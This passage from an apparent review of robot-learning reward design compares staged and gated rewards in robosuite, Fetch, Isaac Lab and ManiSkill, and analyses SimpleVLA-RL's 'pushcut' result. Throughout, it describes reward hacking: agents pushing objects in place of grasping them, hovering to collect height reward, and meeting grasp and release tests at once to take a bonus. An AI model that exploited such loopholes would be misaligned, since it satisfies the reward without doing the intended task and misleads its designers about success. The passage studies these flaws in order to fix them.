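| Push (in PickPlace, towards the target) | Up to 0.10 | Up to 45 | Up to 0.44 |
| Grasp without lifting | 0.35 | 158 | Up to 0.56 |
| Grasp and lift | 0.35 to 0.50 | 158 to 225 | Up to 1 |

Pushing an object receives no more reward than touching it, because neither task rewards moving an object along the floor or table. The dense Fetch reward, however, increased when the block was pushed closer to a goal in the air. In PickPlace, dragging a grasped object along the floor receives a reward of 0.35, the same as holding it still.

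The comparison assumes that the robot gets the hovering reward only for a lifted object. The documentation states this condition but does not give the formula, so anyone relying on it should check that the code enforces it. Without the condition, an object on the floor might add up to 0.2 to the reward by being horizontally close to its container, since hovering raises the reward from 0.5 to 0.7.

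Even then, pushing would probably gain little. If the extra reward for closeness to the container follows the same curve as the reaching reward, the object would have to come within about 5.5 cm of its target point for the extra reward to exceed 0.1, the maximum for reaching. With the gripper 3 cm from the object's centre, the reaching reward is about 0.07, and the object would still have to come within about 8 cm. Because the agent receives only the largest amount, pushing the object up against the wall would add nothing unless the target point was that close on the other side.

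### How much the walls matter

The staged reward discourages pushing while the object is in the starting bin. But an object in its correct container gives a reward of 1 per step, however it got there, which is more than any stage gives. If the containers were just marked areas on a table, without walls, a fast push could still be the best strategy.

The worked example from the Fetch task shows this. The push takes 12 steps, and the grasping agent takes 12 steps to get hold of the object and 8 more to carry it. Suppose that both agents earn the full 0.1 for reaching during their first 12 steps, and that the grasping agent earns 0.7, the highest stage, throughout the carry. Over 50 steps, the returns are

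- **push:** 12 × 0.1 + 38 × 1 = 39.2;
- **grasp and carry:** 12 × 0.1 + 8 × 0.7 + 30 × 1 = 36.8.

If only success were rewarded, pushing would return 38 and carrying 30. With the staged rewards, pushing still leads by 2.4 points, even under generous assumptions about the carry. A slightly slower push would return less than the carry.

The staged reward makes grasping easier to discover, and the walls prevent pushing from being optimal. If the PickPlace reward were used in a task with an open table, grasping would still be easier to discover, but the agent could still end up pushing.

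### With reward shaping off

Without reward shaping, most of the differences in reward between these behaviours disappear. In PickPlace, touching, pushing, grasping and lifting all earn 0, and the only reward is for an object in its correct container. In Lift, touching and pushing earn 0, and lifting the cube earns 1 after scaling.

Pushing still fails in Lift because it cannot raise the cube. In PickPlace, the reward no longer favours lifting over pushing, so the walls are the only obstacle to pushing. The walls also make success very rare for an untrained agent, which has to get the object out of one bin and into the right container before it receives any reward.

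HER would probably have the same problem here as with Fetch's air goals. As long as every object stayed in the starting bin, all the substitute goals would be in that bin too.

### What trained agents did

The clearest account of an agent picking something up comes from an earlier version of the tasks. robosuite grew out of SURREAL, a Stanford project on training robots with many computers at once. In *SURREAL-System*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2019) trained an agent with PPO on Bin Picking, a task with the same aim as PickPlace. The agent worked from small camera images and readings from the arm, and up to 1,024 simulated robots collected experience in parallel. With all 1,024 robots, the agent learned to pick up the can and place it in its bin. Agents trained with fewer robots did not get as far through the task.

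Fan and colleagues do not count how often the agent grasped the can, and they call the hardest tasks only partially solved, but they do describe picking up and placing. Their description also suggests that a large amount of experience helped the agent get beyond the early stages, even in a task where walls made pushing a poor alternative.

For version 1.0, Zhu and colleagues tested SAC on all nine tasks, with five random seeds per experiment. The agents received the exact positions of the objects instead of camera images. SAC solved Lift but made only slow progress on PickPlace, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of exploring during long tasks. They plotted average returns but did not describe how the PickPlace agents handled the objects.

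If reward shaping is on, robosuite returns can still be more informative than Fetch success rates. Zhu and colleagues scaled the reward so that a 500-step episode could earn at most 500. In Lift, an agent that never raises the cube earns at most 0.56 per step, or about 278 in total, so a higher return means it lifted the cube. In single-object PickPlace, an agent that neither grasps the object nor gets it into its container can earn at most 50. With four objects, the limit is 12.5. Returns below these limits are harder to interpret, because an agent might grasp an object briefly and spend the rest of the episode far from it.

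In a smaller project, the Karlsruhe students used the built-in staged reward but did not manage to solve PickPlace. Their first agents, trained with DDPG on very low-resolution images, swung the arm around without approaching anything. With PPO, the Panda robot approached the objects but knocked them about, and its gripper was too imprecise to grasp them. The Sawyer robot made more promising attempts but seemed unable to settle on one object. The reaching reward does not help it choose, because it depends on the distance to whichever object is nearest.

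These failures are weak evidence about pushing. The students stopped training after around 1,000 episodes because of limited computing power, while the return was still rising. An agent that knocks an object away while reaching for it has not learned to push it to a goal, and in PickPlace the agent loses some of its reaching reward when it does this.

Braquet and Patrick ran into almost the opposite problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Manipulation*, a student report from the University of Texas at Austin. They designed their own reward for grasping the cube and moving in Lift, and the agent learned to grasp the cube but then moved the arm more or less at random. In a task with two arms and a large container, the agent soon learned to grasp the handles but never learned to lift. Braquet and Patrick think they probably gave grasping too much weight relative to moving the object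 to its goal.

robosuite's standard amounts avoid the most obvious form of this mistake, because lifting always pays at least as much as grasping. But an agent in PickPlace faces a similar choice at the end of the task, when it has to let go. While it holds the object above the right container, it gets up to 0.7 per step. If it drops the object and misses, it may get no more than 0.1 for the rest of the episode. Suppose the drop succeeds with probability p, and the agent cannot recover from a miss. Ignoring the short time that the object is falling, letting go is worth more only if

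p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.1 > 0.7,

which means that p must be above two thirds. An agent that is still clumsy at dropping objects could therefore earn more by grasping the object, carrying it to the right place and holding it there until the episode ends.

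## Rewards paid only after a grasp or a lift

Under the dense Fetch reward, an agent can earn more by pushing a block beneath a goal in the air. Many newer environments remove this incentive with a gated reward, which counts the distance to the goal only while some test holds:

r = 1[test] × f(distance to goal).

The factor 1[test] is 1 while the test holds and 0 otherwise, and f increases as the object gets closer to the goal. Most designers test for finger contact, a minimum height or a grasp.

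### What the tests exclude

A contact test is met whenever the fingers touch the object, so it can't rule out pushing. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar condition to teach pushing. In its simulated Push Cube task, the robot earns reward for moving the cube towards the goal only once its hand is close to a point just behind the cube.

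A reward unlocked by contact can still encourage lifting if its value depends on the object's height. In *Dexterous Manipulation Transfer via Progressive Kinematic-Dynamic Alignment* (2025), a robot hand can earn the lifting reward once its thumb and another finger touch the object. The reward rises to at most 2 over the first 2 cm. Above 2 cm, it jumps to between 5 and 15, depending on how well the object's position and orientation match the target. A hand that only pushes the object passes the contact test but earns no lifting reward, because the object's height stays at zero.

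*What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* (Yan, Gong and colleagues, 2026) scores human demonstrations for training vision-language-action models, which are large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The score uses contact to separate the approach from the manipulation. It rises to 0.5 as the hand approaches the object and jumps to 0.6 once the fingers begin a contact that lasts at least three frames. The remaining 0.4 comes from progress on the task. The score marks when handling begins, but it counts progress by pushing as much as progress by carrying.

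A height test excludes pushing and dragging if its threshold is higher than the object can reach while touching the table. A 4 cm threshold would be slightly too low for a 5 cm cube, which can balance on a corner with its centre 4.3 cm up. The cube-stacking code in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) subtracts the cube's edge length from the height of its centre and requires the result to exceed 4 cm, so a 5 cm cube must have its centre more than 9 cm up. *COWBOY* (2026) uses a gate with no height threshold, which opens when the object no longer touches the table and the hand is within 15 cm of the object.

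A grasp test should rule out pushing but not dragging, since a robot can hold an object and pull it along the table. But some environments infer a grasp from indirect signs. In UniROS's *RX200 — Pick-and-Place*, the robot counts as grasping a 4 cm cube if the cube is within 5 cm of the hand and the left finger has closed far enough. A gripper that pushes the cube with closed fingers could meet both conditions. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz, 2026) uses a stricter test. Both finger pads must touch the cube, and the robot must lift it by more than 5 mm and hold it there for two consecutive steps.

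| Test | Pushing | Dragging a held object | Throwing the object up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger contact | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded once contact ends |
| Minimum height | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed while it is high enough |
| Reliable grasp test | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Grasp and minimum height | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |

MotrixLab's *Franka Lift Cube* uses the combination in the last row. The robot earns reward for moving the cube toward the goal only while it grasps the cube and holds it above 4 cm. The goals are 25 to 50 cm high, so pushing couldn't complete the task even without this condition, which only removes the partial reward for pushing the cube closer.

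### Isaac Lab's cube-lifting task

Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's software for training robots in simulation, includes a task where an arm lifts a cube to a random target position. *FOCUS* (2026), a paper on training robots to switch from exact simulator data to camera images, gives the code for its version of the task's reward. In the table, d is the cube's distance from the target in metres.

| Term | Weight | Condition or formula |
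|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 10 | exp(−hand–cube distance / 0.1) |
| Closing the fingers | 8 | Full value only within 7 cm of the cube |
| Smoothed lifting | 5 | Rises with height, up to 1.5 |
| Lifting | 15 | Cube above 4 cm |
| Coarse goal tracking | 16 | g × exp(−d / 0.3) |
| Fine goal tracking | 10 | g × exp(−d / 0.05) |

The gate g is 0 up to a height of 4 cm, then rises steadily to 1 at 9 cm. Suppose the goal is 20 cm to the side of the cube and 20 cm above it. Without the gate, pushing the cube to a spot directly beneath the goal would raise the two tracking terms from about 6.3 to 8.4 per step, but with it they stay at zero. The robot can still earn up to 18 for reaching the cube and closing its fingers nearby, even if the cube is not between them, but it has to lift the cube to earn any of the 41 available from the last three terms.

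For its separate Push-Cube task, *FOCUS* also rewards closeness to the goal, but without a gate.

Giving the reward only after a grasp or a lift removes the reward for pushing an object towards a goal in the air, but it doesn't make the first grasp easy to find. Even with exact positions instead of camera images, only one of two training runs on the lifting task reached 50 percent success, whereas both runs on the pushing task did. Two runs per task are too few to measure the difference in difficulty.

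Isaac Lab Arena's *Environment Setup and Validation* also uses a minimum lifting height of 4 cm. Its example log records a lifting reward of 0.105 after one training iteration, although the reaching reward is zero to four decimal places. The object starts at a height of 5.5 cm, so it probably counts as lifted until it drops below the threshold about a twentieth of a second later. This does little harm, but users can replace the cube with a taller object. If that object's centre were more than 4 cm above the table at rest, it would count as lifted without leaving the table, and the robot could earn the tracking reward by pushing it.

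### ManiSkill's PickCube

PickCube belongs to ManiSkill, another collection of simulated robot tasks. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* describes the objective as grasping a cube and moving it to a goal. Before the robot succeeds, its dense reward at each step is

r = R + G + G × P + S.

- R = 1 − tanh(5 × hand–cube distance) rewards reaching.
- G is 1 while the robot grasps the cube and 0 otherwise.
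- P = 1 − tanh(5 × cube–goal distance) rewards closeness to the goal, but G multiplies it, so it counts only during a grasp.
- S applies only when the cube is at the goal and rises to 1 as the robot comes to rest.

When the robot succeeds, the reward is 5 regardless of these terms. Success requires the cube to be within 2.5 cm of the goal and the robot to be almost still, but it doesn't require a grasp. A robot can therefore succeed by pushing the cube to a low enough goal and stopping.

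Goal heights are spread evenly from 0 to 30 cm above a resting cube. Pushing can reach at most the lowest 2.5 cm of that range, or 8.3 percent of the goals, compared with 55.6 percent in the public Fetch task.

For those goals, whether the gate favours grasping depends on when the episode ends. Suppose the goal is at table height, 20 cm from the cube, and, as in the earlier Fetch example, pushing succeeds after 12 steps and grasping and carrying succeeds after 20. The pushing robot's hand stays 4 cm from the cube's centre, and both it and the grasping robot earn 0.8 per step for the first 12 steps.

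| | Push | Grasp and carry |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step at the start of the movement | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Reward per step just before success | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| Reward per step after success | 5 | 5 |
| Return over all 50 steps | About 200 | About 181 |
| Return if the episode ends at success | About 15 | About 35 |

The push earns less at each step before success but reaches the reward of 5 sooner, so it earns more in total over the full 50 steps, despite the gate. If the episode ends at success, the grasp earns more. An agent that has learned to grasp for the other 92 percent of goals may well grasp for the low goals too, but its success rate would not show whether it does.

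A robot can also pass the grasp test while dragging the cube. For a goal 20 cm up and 20 cm to the side, dragging a held cube to the point directly below the goal raises P from 0.11 to 0.24. The robot is unlikely to get stuck at this stage, because it already holds the cube and only has to raise its hand to earn more reward.

A designer who wants every success to involve a grasp can require one in the success condition. *HARBOR* (2026) does this in an example task for Isaac Lab, where the object must be within 10 cm of its target and the robot hand must be holding it stably.

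### Goals on the table

A height gate causes another problem when the goal is on the table, because the reward stops as soon as the robot puts the object down. If the agent has no other reward for finishing, it gets more reward by holding the object above the goal than by placing it there. The designer can reward the final position without a gate, which makes pushing worthwhile again, or have the program record that the robot lifted the object earlier.

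The code in *FOCUS* for a pick-and-place task with two blocks contains two versions of the reward function. The main version records whether the robot has carried the first block, which means grasping it and raising it more than 3 cm above the level of the target block. Once the block is in position, the robot earns a bonus for opening its fingers only if it has carried the block. The second version keeps no such record. A block counts as in position within 7 cm of the target horizontally and 6 cm vertically, so under the second version a robot could push it next to the target block, open its fingers and collect the bonus.

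Another option is to make lifting a separate goal. With its default settings and dense reward, UniROS sets the first goal 15 cm above the cube's starting point and switches to the real goal when the cube gets there. Pushing the cube 10 cm sideways increases its distance from the first goal from 15 to 18 cm, so the agent loses reward. But the formula also adds a bonus whenever the cube is at the real goal, even if it never reached the lift point, so a quick push to a goal on the table could still be worthwhile if the bonus is large enough. The sparse reward depends only on the cube's final position.

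Shi and colleagues instead add a small reward for grasping in a pick-and-place task where the robot has to put an object into a bowl. The sparse reward is 0.2 for grasping the object, 1 for placing it in the bowl and −0.4 if it later leaves the bowl. The reward of 1 does not depend on the grasp, so a robot that got the object into the bowl some other way would receive 1 in total instead of 1.2. The bowl's rim is therefore a better safeguard against pushing than the grasp reward, much like the walls in robosuite's PickPlace.

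The researchers first trained π0.5, a vision-language-action model, to imitate real and simulated demonstrations, then trained it further with this reward. On a real robot, it succeeded in 81 percent of 64 pick-and-place trials, compared with 72 percent for a version trained only to imitate real demonstrations. A trial counted as a success only if the robot grasped the object and released it inside the bowl. The result shows that the method can improve a model already trained on demonstrations of grasping, but it does not show how much the 0.2 in the reward contributed.

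### Objections to gating

Giving a reward only after a grasp or a lift tells the agent how to do the task, which goes against Sutton and Barto's advice to reward only what the designer wants done. Pushing may be the better method, or the only one if the object is too wide for the gripper.

Some tasks do require lifting, such as putting an object into a bowl or on top of another, and a researcher may need a robot that can grasp even if the training task does not require it. Pushing can also be a fault in itself. *GOTT* (2026), which trains robot hands to grasp, rewards keeping the object still while the fingers make contact. This reward discourages the hand from sliding or rotating the object, and it proved important for stable behaviour on real robots.

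The designer can also change the task instead of the reward. Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, wanted a simulated robot to open cabinet doors by the handle. When a cabinet had only one door, the robot could open it by kicking the side, and readily learned to do so from a sparse reward. They removed the single-door cabinets from the task, much as OpenAI removed the table goals in 2017.

Gates also need information that a real robot may not have. A height test needs only the object's position, but contact and grasp tests need further readings. A simulator can supply these easily, and Mu and colleagues suggest using touch sensors to get them on a real robot. They point out that their tests are needed only during training, so a robot trained in simulation can work without them afterwards.

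Agents can also exploit the reward terms meant to make them lift. Nouri and colleagues first rewarded height at every step, and the agent learned to collect the reward by hovering partway up without finishing the task. They then changed the reward to give points only when the cube rises above its greatest height so far in the episode. At 500 points per metre, a 10 cm lift now earns 50 points once, and hovering earns nothing more. *GOTT* guards against throwing by requiring a grasp and capping the lifting reward at a height of 5 cm.

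The main pick-and-place reward in *FOCUS* has a similar loophole. Its grasp test passes when the fingers are less than 50 percent open, but the bonus for letting go requires them to be more than 40 percent open. A robot holding a block between 3.2 and 4 cm wide could meet both conditions at once and collect the bonus without letting go.

### Removing the grasp stage

The clearest test of a gate would be to train the same agent with and without it and count how often the agent lifts the object. None of the studies discussed here does this.

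The experiment closest to this topic is in *DrS*, a method that learns a dense reward from examples of success and failure at each stage of a task. In its pick-and-place task, the three stages are grasping the object, bringing it to a goal in mid-air and coming to rest. When Mu and colleagues merged the first two stages, so that the reward had no separate stage for grasping, new agents still learned the task, but more slowly than with all three stages. They did slightly better than agents whose reward kept the grasp stage but merged the other two. Training failed when the whole task was a single stage.

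A separate grasp stage was therefore not essential in this task. But a learned reward can favour grasping without one, because the successful examples involve picking the object up. Every goal was in mid-air, so pushing could not complete the task, and the experiment does not show what agents would do without a gate when the goals are on the table.

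## SimpleVLA-RL in 2025: pushing after demonstrations of grasping

In *SimpleVLA-RL*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language-action model on demonstrations in which the robot always grasped the object, carried it and put it down. They then let the model practise by trial and error, rewarding it only for completing the task, and in two kinds of task it began to push. They call this behaviour "pushcut", meaning a push-driven shortcut. Because the robot had already learned to grasp, a failure to learn grasping can't fully explain why it pushed, as it might for an agent trained from scratch.

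In one task, the robot has to put a can beside a pot. In the other, it has to put object A to the left or right of object B. Both belong to RoboTwin 2.0, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and in both the object ends up on the table, as with the table goals in Fetch. A revised version of the paper, *SimpleVLA-RL* (2026), appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the same success rates for these tasks.

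### Imitation, then trial and error

The model is a modified version of OpenVLA-OFT, which is built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. It receives a written instruction, an image from one camera and readings from the robot's joints. It outputs the next 25 movements, and the robot carries out all of them before the model gets another image.

In the first training stage, called supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the demonstrated movements. Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on 1,000 demonstrations. RoboTwin generates its demonstrations with scripts, so all demonstrations of a task follow the same plan. Baidu's *Robotwin 2.0 快速实践*, a quick-start guide, reproduces the task descriptions that spell out these plans. The robot should "pick up the can and move it to beside the pot" by grasping the can, moving it upward and placing it. For the other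 task, it should grasp object A and place it 13 cm to one side of object B.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each starting scene, and an attempt gets a reward of 1 if it completes the task and 0 if it doesn't. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others from the same scene:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

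If three of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each success then has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failure about −0.77. Training makes every action in a successful attempt more likely and every action in a failed one less likely. A successful push and a successful grasp from the same scene both get +1.29, because the reward does not depend on how the can reached the pot. Shi and colleagues, by contrast, added a small reward for grasping when they trained a similar model.

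When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, comparing them gives no information, and the algorithm discards the scene. The model therefore needs some initial skill. When Li and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without any demonstrations of the task, the model scored 0 percent before and after training on all five tasks they tested, including the can task and both versions of the placing task. The demonstrations of grasping were apparently needed even for learning to push, presumably because they taught the model to bring its gripper to the object.

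The researchers also changed the algorithm to encourage unusual behaviour. They raised the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model tries actions it rates as unlikely, from 1.0 to 1.6. This makes an action that was 100 times less likely than the most likely one only about 18 times less likely. They also dropped a common penalty for differing too much from an earlier version of the model, partly because it can keep the model from exploring new behaviours. On a different set of tasks, removing the penalty made little difference to the success rate. They don't report whether the model would still have learned to push with the penalty in place.

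SimpleVLA-RL also doesn't explain where the first pushes came from. Failed grasps are a likely source. After the first stage, the model still failed about 72 percent of attempts at the can task, and a gripper that misses its grasp can easily knock the can towards the pot. If the can happens to stop in the right place, the attempt receives the full reward, and training makes the same movements more likely.

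### Why equal rewards can still favour pushing

Li and colleagues attribute the pushing to the outcome-only reward. They argue that because pushing and grasping earn the same reward on completion, the model can explore and find unexpected solutions. This explains why training allows pushing, but not why the model would come to push instead of grasp. If both methods also succeeded equally often, the reward would not lead the algorithm to replace one with the other.

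A difference in success rates is enough, however, to shift the model toward pushing. Suppose a push succeeds 60 percent of the time and a grasp 30 percent, and the model initially pushes in 5 percent of its attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, 50 are pushes, of which 30 succeed, and 950 are grasps, of which 285 succeed. Pushes therefore make up 9.5 percent of the successes. If the model copied the mix of methods among its successes, the ratio of pushes to grasps would double in every round.

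| Round | Share of pushes | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 17% | 35% |
| 4 | 46% | 44% |
| 6 | 77% | 53% |
| 8 | 93% | 58% |
| 10 | 98% | 59.5% |

GRPO also shifts the model towards pushing, although it doesn't copy successes in this way. As long as some attempts are still grasps, pushes get a higher reward on average than the attempts as a whole. The example assumes that the two success rates stay fixed, but in real training the model would get better at grasping too, and the shift towards pushing would stop if grasping also reached a 60 percent success rate.

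Pushing might succeed more often than grasping because it tolerates a less accurate approach, although the can still has to stop in the right place. To grasp a can, the robot has to get one finger on each side of it, but this model has no wrist camera and gets a new image only every 25 steps. Li and colleagues left out the wrist camera, which the official OpenVLA-OFT uses, to make training and inference more efficient. They did not publish separate success rates for pushes and grasps.

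The time limit could also favour pushing. A typical run of the can task takes 151 steps, and placing A to the left of B takes 155. The researchers stopped attempts after 200, 400 or 800 steps, depending on the task. If the limit for the can was 200, a robot that missed its grasp would usually have too little time to start again. Suppose that a push takes 60 steps, and that a single try succeeds 30 percent of the time with either method. Three pushes fit into 200 steps, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

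1 − 0.7³ = 66%,

compared with 30 percent for the single grasp. This assumes that a failed push leaves the can upright and within reach. With a limit of 800 steps, there would be time for five grasps, which would succeed 83 percent of the time, and thirteen pushes, which would succeed 99 percent of the time. Pushing would still be ahead, but by much less. Training the model with different time limits would therefore show whether time pressure matters.

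Unlike the Fetch reward, SimpleVLA-RL's reward has no penalty for each step, so a success earns 1 whether it takes 60 steps or 150. The published training formula may still favour quick successes, because it averages over the actions in each attempt. An action in a successful 60-step push would then count 2.5 times as much as one in a successful 150-step grasp, so training could reinforce pushing faster than grasping even if both were equally reliable.

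Li and colleagues describe pushing as "a more efficient solution" and add in the 2025 version that training gradually eliminates less efficient behaviours. The conference version keeps only the first claim. Li and colleagues do not report how many steps the pushes took in either version. *RLinf-VLA* (2025) offers some support for the idea that reinforcement learning makes movements more direct. In a small test on a real robot, a model trained only by imitation copied habits from human operators, such as rotating the gripper before pushing a drawer shut. After reinforcement learning in simulation, the model pushed the drawer more directly. Both models succeeded in 8 of 10 trials. The task already called for pushing, so the test does not show whether a model would give up grasping to save time.

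### What the success rates show

The researchers tested each model on 100 new scenes. They also repeated the whole procedure with only 100 demonstrations per task. The table gives success rates for the three tasks where they describe pushing and two others where the robot has to pick something up.

| Task | 100 demonstrations | After reinforcement learning | 1,000 demonstrations | After reinforcement learning |
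|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can beside pot | 9.4% | 51.6% | 28.1% | 61.2% |
| A to the left of B | 7.8% | 25.0% | 37.5% | 45.3% |
| A to the right of B | 7.8% | 27.2% | 28.7% | 37.5% |
| Phone on stand | 10.1% | 18.8% | 17.1% | 39.6% |
| Pick up two bottles | 1.2% | 4.3% | 29.7% | 68.3% |

With 1,000 demonstrations, success on the can task more than doubled, from 28.1 to 61.2 percent. Li and colleagues illustrate pushing with images of this task and of placing A to the right of B, but they do not report how many of the successes were pushes. The 61.2 percent could consist entirely of pushes, or of 55 percentage points of improved grasps and 6 points of pushes. The increase resembles the example above, in which success rises from about 30 to 60 percent as pushing takes over, but it would look the same if the model had become twice as good at grasping.

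Reinforcement learning also improved success on tasks that a robot can't solve by pushing an object along the table. In one RoboTwin task, the robot has to lift a pot by 15 cm with both arms, and success rose from 10.1 to 64.1 percent. In another, it has to pass a microphone from one arm to the other, and success rose from 45.3 to 89.2 percent. Both gains are larger than the 33.1-point gain for the can. Placing A to the left of B had the smallest gain of the 12 tasks in the main comparison, at 7.8 points.

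The gains on the placing tasks are also uncertain. With 100 test scenes, the difference between two success rates in this range has a standard error of about 7 points, so gains of 7.8 and 8.8 points could be due to chance. The researchers ran each test three times, but repeating the same scenes removes little of this uncertainty. The gain for the can is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

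The results with fewer demonstrations are weak evidence that pushing did matter. In all three tasks where the researchers describe pushing, reinforcement learning added more after 100 demonstrations than after 1,000, with average gains of 26 and 17 points. In the other two tasks, the pattern was reversed, with average gains of 6 points after 100 demonstrations and 31 after 1,000. One would expect this if pushing can make up for poor grasping when a robot has to move a can, but not when it has to put a phone on a stand.

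Li and colleagues explain the weak results differently, arguing that reinforcement learning achieves little when the model's initial success rate is too low. This fits the bottle task, where the model started at 1.2 percent and rarely produced a success to learn from. It fits the phone task less well, because the model started at 10.1 percent, slightly higher than in the three tasks with pushing, but gained only 8.7 points. Putting a phone on a stand may be harder to improve for other reasons, such as the precision it requires, and two tasks are too few to rule this out.

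The researchers could count pushes by rerunning the test scenes with the models from before and after reinforcement learning and recording whether the can leaves the table. For scenes in which only the later model succeeds, this would mostly settle whether it had learned to push the can or to grasp it better.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues trained π0.5, the model that Shi and colleagues also used, on eight RoboTwin tasks together, including the can task, placing A to the left of B, lifting the pot and picking up the bottles. This run could show whether a model still pushes some objects when it also has to lift others. A model that grasps the bottles well might keep grasping the can. The researchers published training curves to show that the run was stable, but they don't describe how the robot moved the can.

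### A better solution or a shortcut

Li and colleagues regard the pushing as a success for reinforcement learning. They argue that imitation can only reproduce what is in the demonstrations, whereas rewarding the outcome lets a model find strategies that nobody showed it. They compare pushcut to the "Aha Moment" in DeepSeek-R1, a language model that developed new ways of reasoning during reinforcement learning.

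This view is reasonable if the task is to get the can next to the pot. In the 2025 version of the paper, the objective is to transport cans to positions adjacent to the pots, which a push achieves. RoboTwin's sample instructions for placing one object beside another include verbs like "move" and "set", which don't require a grasp either. The scripts grasp the can because their programmers chose that method, which may not be the best one for this robot. If the model is bad at grasping, requiring a grasp may mean the can reaches the pot less often.

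A designer who needs the robot to lift the can would see the same behaviour as a shortcut. The task description that Baidu reproduces asks the robot to pick up the can and move it upward. A pushed can may catch on a cable or the edge of a mat and fall over, which lifting avoids. On a crowded table, pushing can also shove other objects aside. If the designer chose the can task to teach grasping, the reported success rate of 61.2 percent is weak evidence of whether the training worked.

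The two views differ on the purpose of the task, so a higher success rate doesn't show which is right. Whether the push counts as specification gaming depends on which description of the task one uses, as with the table goals in Fetch. A designer who wants the object lifted can make lifting a condition of success, as some of the gated tasks do. In the 60 and 30 percent example, the push would then get no reward, and the policy could learn only from the 30 percent of grasps that succeed.

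Because the model could already grasp, the difficulty of discovering a grasp can't fully explain why it switched to pushing. The switch is what one would expect if pushing earned more reward on average. But the model's grasps were unreliable, and under this reward a push has little or no advantage over a grasp that always succeeds in time. Pushing may therefore have been the better choice for this model without being the best way to do the task.

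### Pushing an object to make it graspable

Sometimes a robot has to push an object before it can grasp it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Pushing and Grasping Objects from Ungraspable Poses*, trained a robot to pick up large flat objects that were too wide for its gripper. The training objects were 16.5 to 26 cm across and 6 cm high. The gripper could open wide enough to span their height, but it couldn't get a finger underneath an object lying flat on the table. The robot learned to push the object until part of it stuck out over the table's edge, then grasp the overhanging part.

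Each attempt followed a fixed schedule:

1. For 144 steps, the robot pushed the object towards the edge.
2. For 48 steps, a conventional motion planner moved the gripper to a starting position for the grasp.
3. For 84 steps, the robot looked for a good place to grasp.
4. For the last 44 steps, it closed the gripper and lifted.

The same neural network controlled both the pushing and the search for a grasp. The reward was 1 point for getting the object into a 5 cm strip near the edge, minus 1 point if the object fell or was about to fall, and 5 points for a successful grasp. A further penalty grew as the gripper moved away from the object's centre line. Zhang and colleagues counted a trial as successful only if the object rose more than 5 cm, so a good push without a lift was a failure.

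This differs from pushcut because the push prepares the grasp instead of replacing it. Designers who want a grasp have to be careful about what they penalise, because a reward or success condition that ruled out all pushing would make the task impossible. In this study, the designers could leave the robot free to push because success still required a lift.

The method also worked on new shapes. With the best version of the training, the robot picked up objects with sloping sides in more than 80 percent of simulated tests. These included shapes that earlier methods could not handle because those methods relied on pushing the object against a wall. The researchers transferred the policy to a real robot without further training.

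### Tests on physical robots

Li and colleagues trained their approach entirely in simulation, then tested it on two real robot arms. With 50 trials per task, reinforcement learning raised the average success rate from 17.5 to 38.5 percent. The results cover stacking bowls, placing an empty cup, picking up a bottle and clicking a bell, but the paper's text lists handing over a block instead of placing the cup. Neither list includes the can task or placing A beside B, so these tests don't show whether the learned pushes work outside the simulator.

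That gap matters because pushing depends heavily on friction. A can may slide past the pot on a smooth table or tip over on a rougher one, especially if the gripper pushes near the top. Grasping can also fail on a real robot. When the researchers tested picking up a bottle, the model trained only by imitation never succeeded, and reinforcement learning raised its success rate to only 14 percent. They explain that the bottle falls over if the arm is not perfectly aligned on the first attempt.

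*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) also adds reinforcement learning after imitation and reports improvements on real robots.

| Task | Imitation only | With reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Hit a block with a hammer | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Stack two bowls | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Pick up two bottles | 0 of 20 | 7 of 20 |

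These results make it more credible that skills learned this way carry over to real robots, but pushing an object across the table is not enough to complete any of the four tasks. None of the later work discussed here repeats the can task while counting pushes or requiring the robot to lift the can to succeed.
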